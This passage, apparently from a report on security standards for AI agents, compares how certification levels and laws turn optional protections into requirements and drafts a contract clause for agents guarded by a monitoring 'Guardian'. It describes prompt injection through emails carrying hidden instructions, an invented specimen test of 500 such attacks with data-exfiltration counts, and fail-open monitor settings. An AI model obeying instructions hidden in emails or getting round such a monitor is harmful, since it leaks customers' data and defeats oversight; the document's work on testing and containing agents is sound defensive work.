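The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later charged TRUSTe with skipping promised annual rechecks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and with misrepresenting itself as a nonprofit (FTC, 2015). The FTC announced a $200,000 settlement in November 2014 (FTC, 2014) and the final order the next year. The charges don't confirm Edelman's figures, but they do mean that people who saw the seal during those years couldn't tell whether anyone had checked the site recently.

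LEED, a certification for green buildings, has much more informative levels: Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum. Builders collect points for features such as efficient heating. In the 2009 version, Silver started at 50 points, Gold at 60 and Platinum at 80. *Performance or Marketing Benefits?* (Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini, 2014) found that buildings cluster at or just above these thresholds.

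The clustering shows that builders care about the label. A builder with 58 points has a strong reason to find the two more needed for Gold, while one with 62 has little reason to add any. The extra points may bring real improvements, or they may be the cheapest ones. Either way, the buyer of a Gold building should expect something close to 60 points, much as Grossman's buyer expects exactly six apples.

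AARM's levels create a similar incentive. A product that meets two of the three extra requirements for AARM Extended gets the same Core label as a product that meets none, so a supplier that can't narrow credentials can't get a better label by measuring drift.

Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for internet-connected devices, which began in 2020, puts one of four levels on the label:

1. The device meets basic requirements, such as unique default passwords and software updates.
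2. The manufacturer also designed it with security in mind, for example by assessing likely threats.
3. An approved laboratory has also examined its software for known weaknesses.
4. An approved laboratory has also tried to break into it.

The first two levels rest on the manufacturer's declaration, so a higher number means more protection at the bottom of the scale and mostly better checking at the top. A shopper can see that 4 is better than 1 without knowing this. The label lasts at most three years and expires sooner if the manufacturer stops providing security updates for the device.

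The US Cyber Trust Mark has a single level. Under rules the Federal Communications Commission adopted in March 2024, a code beside the mark links to details such as how long the maker will provide updates. Having one level keeps the front of the box simple, but it corresponds to the model above with one name instead of two, so only buyers who scan the code can tell a strong product from a barely adequate one. UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead the program, withdrew in December 2025, before the mark had reached the shops.

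### A claim that buyers could read

Recent proposals for agents aim to make suppliers' claims themselves more informative. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), a draft architecture, calls for suppliers to make claims that are "bounded and testable". *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what such a claim should contain.

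The profile covers one agent as a particular institution has set it up. It describes how independently the agent works, what setting it works in, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. It also lists what the claim doesn't cover and which changes would void it. Each important statement comes with its basis, such as a measurement, a configuration file or somebody's word.

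There are three levels of evidence. At Level 1 the institution describes its agent, at Level 2 it tests the agent itself, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs the tests. If the evidence differs between the four parts of the claim, the weakest part sets the headline. For example, an agent with independently tested limits on its actions but untested controls would have a headline of

min(3, 3, 3, 1) = 1

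This rule stops a supplier from advertising its best result as if it applied to everything. The level names are less helpful, because Level 2 is called "Validated" and Level 3 "Verified", and few buyers would guess that only "Verified" means an outsider ran the tests. The proposal is a working draft, and its first practical test will be whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words.

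The specimen below adapts these ideas to a Guardian. The product and all the results are invented.

| Item | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Product** | Example Guard 4.2, for email assistants | Supplier's statement |
| **Standard** | ACS version 0.1.0, June 2026 text: ACS-Core, ACS-Trace and ACS-Audit | Independent laboratory |
| **Not supported** | The other four profiles; hooks for stored memory; separate credentials for each action | Supplier's statement |
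| **If the Guardian does not answer** | The action does not run | Laboratory stopped the Guardian in 50 sessions |
| **Attacks** | 500 emails with hidden instructions; private data left the company 190 times without the product and 6 times with it | Independent laboratory |
| **Ordinary work** | 200 tasks; the assistant completed 192 without the product and 181 with it | Independent laboratory |
| **Tested setup** | Named versions of the model and host software, two tools (mail and a customer database), and the supplier's published policy | Configuration files |
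| **Do not rely on this claim for** | Other tools, agents that move money, or several agents working together | Supplier's statement |
| **Expires** | 28 February 2027, or earlier if the model, tools, credentials or policy change | Supplier's commitment |

The attack results show a buyer how well the Guardian stops attacks, and the ordinary tasks show how much legitimate work it also blocks. A buyer needs both, because a Guardian that blocked everything would score perfectly against attacks. The results apply only to the tested setup, so a customer with a different policy or an extra tool should repeat the attacks on its own installation. For this reason, Hsu and colleagues accept a supplier's tests as evidence but not as a substitute for a claim about the customer's own agent.

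The claims in Hsu and colleagues' worked examples last only a month, so the expiry date is less strict than it may look. Suppliers that frequently update their models would need to automate most of the tests to keep a claim like this current.

Many buyers won't read nine rows, so the supplier also needs a short version for the product page: "ACS-Core + Trace + Audit (June 2026 text). No origin labels, signatures or component inventory. Valid to 28 February 2027." The second sentence matters most because buyers who have never heard of the profiles can still learn from it which protections are missing.

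## How purchasing rules and laws turn options into requirements

A supplier can leave out an optional profile as long as its customers accept that. A government department can remove that choice by requiring a particular level of the standard in its contracts, a legislature can require it by law, and an insurer can make it a condition of a policy, all without changing the standard. Governments have imposed such requirements for websites, office networks, defense contractors and security products, though in 2026 the US government partly reversed them in two of its programs.

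### Web accessibility laws chose the middle level

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) describe how to make web pages usable by people with disabilities, with criteria sorted into levels A, AA and AAA. Level A includes text descriptions for images. Level AA adds a minimum contrast between text and background, and level AAA raises that minimum and adds sign-language interpretation for recorded video.

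W3C's *Understanding Conformance* (2007) says that most standards have only one level, and that WCAG has three because some situations require or allow more accessibility than others. In reply to a public comment, Guarino Reid, Vanderheiden and Cooper (2007) added a note advising against requiring AAA, the top level, as a general policy for entire sites, because some content cannot satisfy all of its criteria.

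Level A, the lowest, has the opposite problem. University of California's *Electronic Accessibility* says that it "does not achieve broad accessibility for many situations", so the university recommends AA. Lawmakers have mostly chosen AA too. US federal agencies must meet it under Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, and a 2024 Justice Department rule sets it as the standard for state and local governments. In Europe, regulators use the technical standard EN 301 549, which contains the A and AA criteria, for public-sector sites. Disability World's *Conformance level* also lists EN 301 549 as the route to AA under the European Accessibility Act, which covers many private services, such as online shops.

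Lawmakers could require level AA in a few words because W3C had already named it and fixed its list of criteria. Disability World points out that a site that meets level A and half of the AA criteria cannot claim to be "partially AA compliant". A law could name an ACS profile just as easily, but it would have to list the nine recommended hooks one by one because they have no collective name.

The level is still ambiguous without the version. AA meant 38 criteria in WCAG 2.0, 50 in 2.1 and 55 in 2.2. Section 508 uses 2.0 and the 2024 rule uses 2.1, so a federal website and a city website can both be required to meet AA but have different obligations.

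### Most home pages still fail

Every year WebAIM, an accessibility organization, runs an automated test on the home pages of a million leading websites. The share with at least one detected WCAG failure was 97.8% in 2019, 94.8% in 2025 and 95.9% in 2026, according to Ott's *This still not for everyone*. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports that the average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1 in the last year. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) points out that the results worsened even though the European Accessibility Act had taken effect on 28 June 2025, before the February 2026 scan.

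These figures don't measure the effect of the laws. Many of the million sites have no legal duty to meet AA, and nobody knows how they would have scored without the laws. A single error is enough for a page to count as failing, but software can detect only some failures, and WebAIM warns that a page without detected errors may still not conform.

Six types of error account for 96% of those detected, and Ott notes that they have been the same six in every year of the study. They include low-contrast text and images without descriptions, which a developer can find with a free tool. Lawmakers chose a sensible level and W3C published clear criteria, but nobody checks most sites before they go live. Enforcement usually starts with a complaint or a lawsuit, long after the site's owner has paid the developer.

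When a level becomes compulsory, companies also start selling cheap ways to claim it. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered accessiBe to pay $1 million over claims that its automated plug-in could make any website conform to WCAG. An agent standard named in a law would attract similar products.

A website can meet every accessibility criterion and still be hard for some people with disabilities to use, so W3C recommends usability testing that includes them. The equivalent for an agent is to test it with attacks after confirming that it has the required features.

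### Cyber Essentials: one set of controls, two kinds of proof

The British government started Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organizations against common, unsophisticated attacks. It has five groups of controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on user access and protection against malware.

Cyber Essentials has two tiers, which require the same controls. For the basic certificate, an organization answers a questionnaire, a senior person confirms the answers and a certification body reviews them. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organization's computers and scans its network. A customer that insists on Plus therefore gets better evidence that its supplier has those controls in place.

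Since October 2014, central government departments have required Cyber Essentials for certain contracts, such as those where a supplier handles citizens' personal information. The department decides which tier the risk justifies and can accept equivalent proof. This arrangement suits AI agents well because the department, unlike a standards body, knows what data the supplier will handle.

The evidence that the controls work is encouraging but limited. The government reports that organizations with the controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Part of that difference is probably because companies careful enough to apply for certification may also be careful in ways the scheme does not measure. A 2024 government evaluation found that most certified organizations felt better protected, but their opinion of a certificate they paid for is weaker evidence than a count of claims.

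Requiring Cyber Essentials also works because the scheme's aims are modest. A small company can manage its five basic controls, so a department can require them without losing most of its bidders. The certificate isn't designed to show that a supplier could withstand a skilled attacker, so a department that needs such protection has to ask for something else.

### CMMC: the outside checks that did not start

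The US Department of Defense tried to require much more. Since 2017, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to follow security requirements written by NIST, and for years they mostly reported their own compliance. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* describes a 2022 review in which the department's inspector general examined ten research contractors and found all of them in violation.

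The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to fix this. Its first two levels changed what contractors had to prove before they could win a contract, but added almost no new security requirements.

| Level | Security requirements | Planned check | Check in force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 15 basic requirements | Self-assessment every year | The same |
| **2** | 110 requirements from NIST SP 800-171 | For many contractors, an outside assessment from 10 November 2026 | Self-assessment every three years, confirmed annually |
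| **3** | Level 2 plus further controls from NIST SP 800-172 | Government assessment from November 2027 | Suspended |

The Department of War suspended the November phase on 13 July 2026, before it began, but kept the self-assessments and selected government checks, according to *About CMMC*, the program's official page. Contracting officers also had to remove demands for outside assessments from current solicitations and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), though some contractors had already paid for one.

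Officials gave two main reasons. The first was a shortage of assessors. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*, more than 100,000 companies needed an assessment and only about 100 assessors could provide one. CSIS has more exact figures for late 2025, when there were 92 approved organizations with 633 certified assessors. A certificate would have lasted three years, so if the department's figure for companies is right, each organization would have had to complete about

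100,000 / (3 × 92) ≈ 362

assessments a year, or more than one every working day. A problem this large was visible well before July. The Government Accountability Office had warned that the department had not shown whether the workforce could meet demand.

The second reason was cost. The Pentagon put a small company's first outside assessment at about $102,000, of which roughly $31,000 would go to the assessor and the rest to preparation and staff time. The Small Business Administration's estimate of up to $594,000 covers total costs. CSIS notes that critics sometimes confuse the cost of the assessment with the cost of the security, which contractors should have been paying for since 2017. Companies' comments support this distinction. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* describes internal summaries of 997 responses to the department's request for feedback, in which companies often complained about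 software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some named the assessor's fee.

The argument about cost therefore doesn't settle whether outside checks were worthwhile. A contractor that finds the 110 requirements too expensive has the same difficulty under self-assessment, but is under less pressure to admit it. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) bases its headline on two industry surveys, both from companies that sell products or services to contractors. False self-assessments still carry a risk under the False Claims Act, and Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* suggests that this risk may have grown.

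Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reported that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, defended the pause by saying "Compliance doesn't equal security". Davies objected to checks that describe a company at a single moment and wanted something more continuous. This is a fair criticism of a three-year certificate, but a self-assessment every three years has the same fault and less evidence behind it. Davies also acknowledged that assessors had asked how contractors would now prove that they follow the rules, and said the department still had to resolve this.

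Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the program's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, including a possible narrower restart of the outside assessments. But Hive Systems stressed that the department had approved no change and set no new date.

Buyers can extend a security requirement beyond the work that needs it. CSIS found that large contractors had been demanding CMMC Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work did not currently require it, in case they handled sensitive information later. A company that requires every ACS profile for every agent would make the same mistake with, say, an agent that only searches public web pages.

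The Defense Department's rule also fixes which version of NIST's requirements contractors must follow. The department still enforces Revision 2, although NIST published Revision 3 in 2024. Fixing the revision spared contractors a sudden change, but they must follow an older text until somebody updates the rule.

### Common Criteria: from depth of checking to fixed profiles

The US government changed course more successfully with the Common Criteria, the scheme mentioned earlier in connection with British card terminals. It grades how thoroughly a laboratory examines a product, from Evaluation Assurance Level 1 (EAL1) to EAL7. Buyers often took a higher number to mean a safer product.

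An EAL number doesn't show which protections the laboratory examined. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002 under requirements meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". The evaluation was fairly deep, but the requirements left out most of the attackers that a computer on the internet faces.

Around 2010, the body that runs the US scheme began to replace these general levels with protection profiles. A protection profile is a fixed list of requirements for one kind of product, such as a firewall or a mobile phone, and the tests that a laboratory must run. Unlike with a profile in ACS, a supplier cannot leave out parts of the list at will. Two laboratories that follow the same test instructions should reach the same result. For network devices, the tests include altering individual bytes in the opening messages of an encrypted connection and confirming that the device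 refuses to continue.

Under US purchasing rules, national security systems generally have to use commercial security products that have passed an evaluation against an approved profile, so a supplier that wants to sell to them has to meet every requirement in that profile.

Relying on profiles has drawbacks. A new kind of product has to wait until someone writes a profile for it, and evaluators examine a product's design less deeply than they did under the higher assurance levels. A bad profile also standardizes a bad choice, as the requirements behind the Windows certificate did. But a buyer can read one document and know what every product on the list must do.

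A group of large buyers could write a similar profile for a specific job, such as agents that read outside email and can reach customer records. The profile would specify ACS-Provenance and the memory hooks, fix the setting for when a Guardian does not answer, and include a set of attacks. That would reduce the 48 possible kinds of ACS deployment to one for that job, without forcing the same choices on a coding tool.

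### A requirement that became an option again

From 2022, the White House budget office required US agencies to get a signed statement from software producers saying the producers had followed secure development practices drawn from a NIST framework. Producers made the statement themselves, on a standard form.

*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum known as M-26-05, canceled that policy in January 2026. Agencies may still use the form but no longer have to. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the result as a shift from uniform requirements to a separate approach for each agency, with the NIST framework now only a reference.

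Vought called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. "Unproven" is partly fair, because a producer's signature on a form is weak evidence and the government had published little to show that the forms made software safer. But the memorandum offers no evidence for the new approach either. It leaves each agency to design its own checks. A large agency with security engineers may design better checks than the form, but a small agency may ask for less than the form did.

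In January 2026, suppliers that had followed the framework only because agencies demanded it lost that reason, although neither the framework's text nor any product had changed. A buyer who relies on such a policy should therefore write the requirement into the contract as well. Under M-26-05, for example, agencies may add a term that requires a producer to supply a current software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in its software, on request. For cloud services, the memorandum advises agencies to ask for the inventory of the running system.

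### What the EU AI Act gives to a product that follows a standard

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and protect against attacks. These duties are broad, so a provider may be unsure how much logging is enough.

Under Article 40, authorities presume that a system that conforms to harmonized standards meets the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A standard counts as harmonized only if a European standards body wrote it at the European Commission's request and the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal. Authorities can still challenge the presumption with evidence that the system falls short.

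ACS and AARM are not harmonized standards, so conformance to either, at any level or profile, gives no presumption of conformity. The European standards bodies are writing their own set, on subjects such as risk management, logging, cybersecurity and quality management. The quality management draft was the first to reach public consultation, in October 2025. When the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in November 2025, no standard for them had been referenced in the Official Journal, and the missing standards were a main reason for the proposal. Under an amendment in July 2026, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

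Under a similar EU law, regulators restricted a weak option without removing it from the text of the standards. EN 18031 is a set of security standards for internet-connected radio equipment, including many household devices. It lets a manufacturer design a device whose owner may choose not to set a password. When the Commission published references to the standards in January 2025, it added a restriction that denies the presumption of conformity to devices that use this option. The manufacturer can still sell such a device after an outside body has assessed it, but this makes the option much more expensive.

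The EU could treat an agent standard the same way if it ever harmonized one. A regulator could accept ACS but refuse the presumption of conformity to any deployment that lets actions proceed when the Guardian does not respond. Until then, a provider can offer its ACS records as evidence that it keeps logs, but it has to explain why they are sufficient. A core-only record that omits the content of requests would be harder to defend for a system that decides who gets a job interview.

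### State laws that reward a named framework

Some US states offer companies that follow a security framework a defense in court instead of requiring them to follow one. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued by customers after a data breach can defend itself by proving that it had a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a framework on the law's list. The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, two sets of NIST controls and the ISO/IEC 27000 family. Because the company has to supply the proof, a compliance label would be of little use without records to support it.

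When a framework's publisher revises it, Ohio gives companies one year to adopt the new version. NIST published version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2024, so a company that still followed the old version in March 2025 could no longer count on the defense.

Texas bases its requirements on company size. Since September 2025, businesses with fewer than 250 employees can avoid exemplary damages (extra damages meant to punish) after a breach if they had a suitable security program. Those with fewer than 20 employees need simple measures such as password rules and staff training, those with 20 to 99 need a basic set of controls published by the Center for Internet Security, and those with 100 to 249 need a full framework. The legislature chose the level for each group, so a company with 150 employees can't qualify by meeting the easiest one.

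Texas also has an AI law, in force since January 2026. It protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognized framework for managing AI risk. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered a defense based on similar frameworks, but in 2026, before the act's main duties took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law. So a supplier should check the current text of the law before it tells customers that a framework will protect them in court.

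Neither ACS nor AARM is on any of these lists. They also differ in purpose from a risk management framework, which covers how an organization identifies and handles risks. A company could use a Guardian as part of a program that follows such a framework, but installing one would not by itself qualify the company for the defense.

### Whether a core-only product would be enough

The table considers a supplier whose only evidence is that its product conforms to ACS-Core.

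| Rule | What the rule names | Is ACS-Core enough? |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyber Essentials contract** | Five groups of controls across an organization | No |
| **CMMC Level 2** | 110 requirements for systems that hold sensitive information | No, though the Guardian may help with a few, such as logging |
| **US Common Criteria list** | An approved profile for the kind of product | No |
| **M-26-05** | Nothing in particular, since each agency decides | Only if the agency accepts it |
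| **Article 40 of the EU AI Act** | A harmonized standard | No |
| **Ohio and Texas defenses** | Listed or recognized frameworks | No |

Adding all six profiles would change few of these answers, because the rules refer to other documents. The stronger profiles would give a supplier better evidence for some requirements, but they wouldn't satisfy a whole rule. For now, the difference between core-only and full conformance matters legally mainly when a contract mentions it.

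This could mislead buyers in two ways. A supplier may present ACS conformance as a step towards legal compliance, although no law on this list gives it that effect. A product that satisfies one of these laws may also lack the agent protections a buyer needs, because most of the texts behind the laws were written before agents were in common use. For example, an office can hold Cyber Essentials Plus certification and still run an assistant that obeys any instruction it finds in an email.

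### Where agent standards stand

NIST is the most likely source of an agent requirement for US agencies, but its work is still voluntary and unfinished. In its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, NIST promises "voluntary guidelines" to inform industry-led standards, support for open protocols, and research on security and identity. The center behind the initiative is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, because a September 2026 executive order directed federal departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

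NIST's control overlays have a clearer route to becoming compulsory. US agencies already choose security controls for their systems from a NIST catalog called SP 800-53. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a selection of these controls for one kind of system, with added guidance. If an agency adopted an overlay for AI agents, the overlay's protections would become requirements for that agency's AI agents and probably for its suppliers.

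NIST proposed overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents in August 2025. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, both were still proposed uses at the project's last update in October 2026, and the only outline it had released concerned predictive AI. The project was called COSAiS until that month, so a contract that cites it by the old name needs a note explaining the change.

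Least privilege may be required before the overlays arrive, because it is already in the SP 800-53 catalog and in NIST's standard selection for moderate-risk systems. An agency that runs an agent on such a system would normally have to limit the agent's access, even though AARM only recommends narrow credentials and ACS omits them. NIST is now working on how to do this for agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and what they may do. A draft NIST report (2026) on attacks against agents and ways to reduce the damage is open for comment until 18 December and should at least give contracts a common vocabulary.

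Private buyers have not yet turned the optional protections into requirements. No public tender is known to require ACS or AARM at a stated level. The clearest financial link is still AIUC-1's own insurance. A discount from an independent insurer for agents with a named set of protections would mean more, because that insurer would be risking its own money on a standard it did not create.

### A sample contract clause

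A single buyer can require the optional protections by contract, without waiting for a law. The clause below is for a company that wants an agent to read outside email and look up customer records, and that will run both the agent and the Guardian itself. The numbers are examples, and a lawyer would need to adapt the wording.

> (1) The Supplier shall deliver an agent and a Guardian that conform to the Agent Control Standard, version 0.1.0, in the text at commit [identifier] of [date]. Both shall support ACS-Core, ACS-Inspect, ACS-Provenance and ACS-Audit. (2) The agent shall also report every document retrieval, every read from or write to stored memory, and every sub-agent start, before the step takes effect. (3) The Supplier shall deliver the product with all these features switched on. The Guardian shall refuse any session in which the agent does not declare every profile in item 1. If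 the Guardian returns no decision, the action shall not run. (4) The agent shall be able to reach its tools only through the Guardian. Each action shall use a credential that permits only that action and expires within ten minutes. (5) Before acceptance, an assessor whom the Customer chooses shall run the attacks in Annex A and the ordinary tasks in Annex B on the Customer's own installation, with and without the Guardian. With the Guardian, customer data shall reach an unauthorized recipient in no more than 1% of the attacks, and the agent shall complete at least 90% of the tasks that it completes without the Guardian. The assessor shall send the full report to the Customer. (6) The assessor shall repeat the tests every six months and before the Supplier changes the model or adds a tool. The Supplier shall provide a current inventory of the running system's components within five working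 days of a request. (7) When the standard's owners publish a new version, the Supplier shall conform to it within twelve months and shall not remove any protection listed here. (8) The Supplier shall report any breach of items 1 to 4 within two working days of discovering it. The Customer may suspend the agent and withhold payment until the product passes the tests again.

Item 1 cites a commit, which identifies one exact state of the project's files, because ACS changed its core in June 2026 without changing its version number. The item leaves out the ACS-Crypto profile because this customer controls both ends of the exchange. If the Supplier ran the Guardian, the customer would have good reason to add the profile and to require a signature on every message, since the profile requires only support for signing.

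Item 3 requires the Guardian to refuse an under-equipped agent, which is otherwise optional, and reverses the default for a Guardian that does not respond. Items 2 and 4 have to state their protections explicitly because no ACS profile contains them. Before signing, the customer should check that the agent product can report the events in item 2.

Item 5 is the most expensive part. A small company might not be able to pay for an assessor, and if many customers demanded one at once, they could run into the same shortage that stopped CMMC. A small company could instead accept the Supplier's own report of the same tests and repeat twenty of the attacks itself. Several customers of one Supplier could also share an assessor for the main tests, and each check only its own tools and policy.
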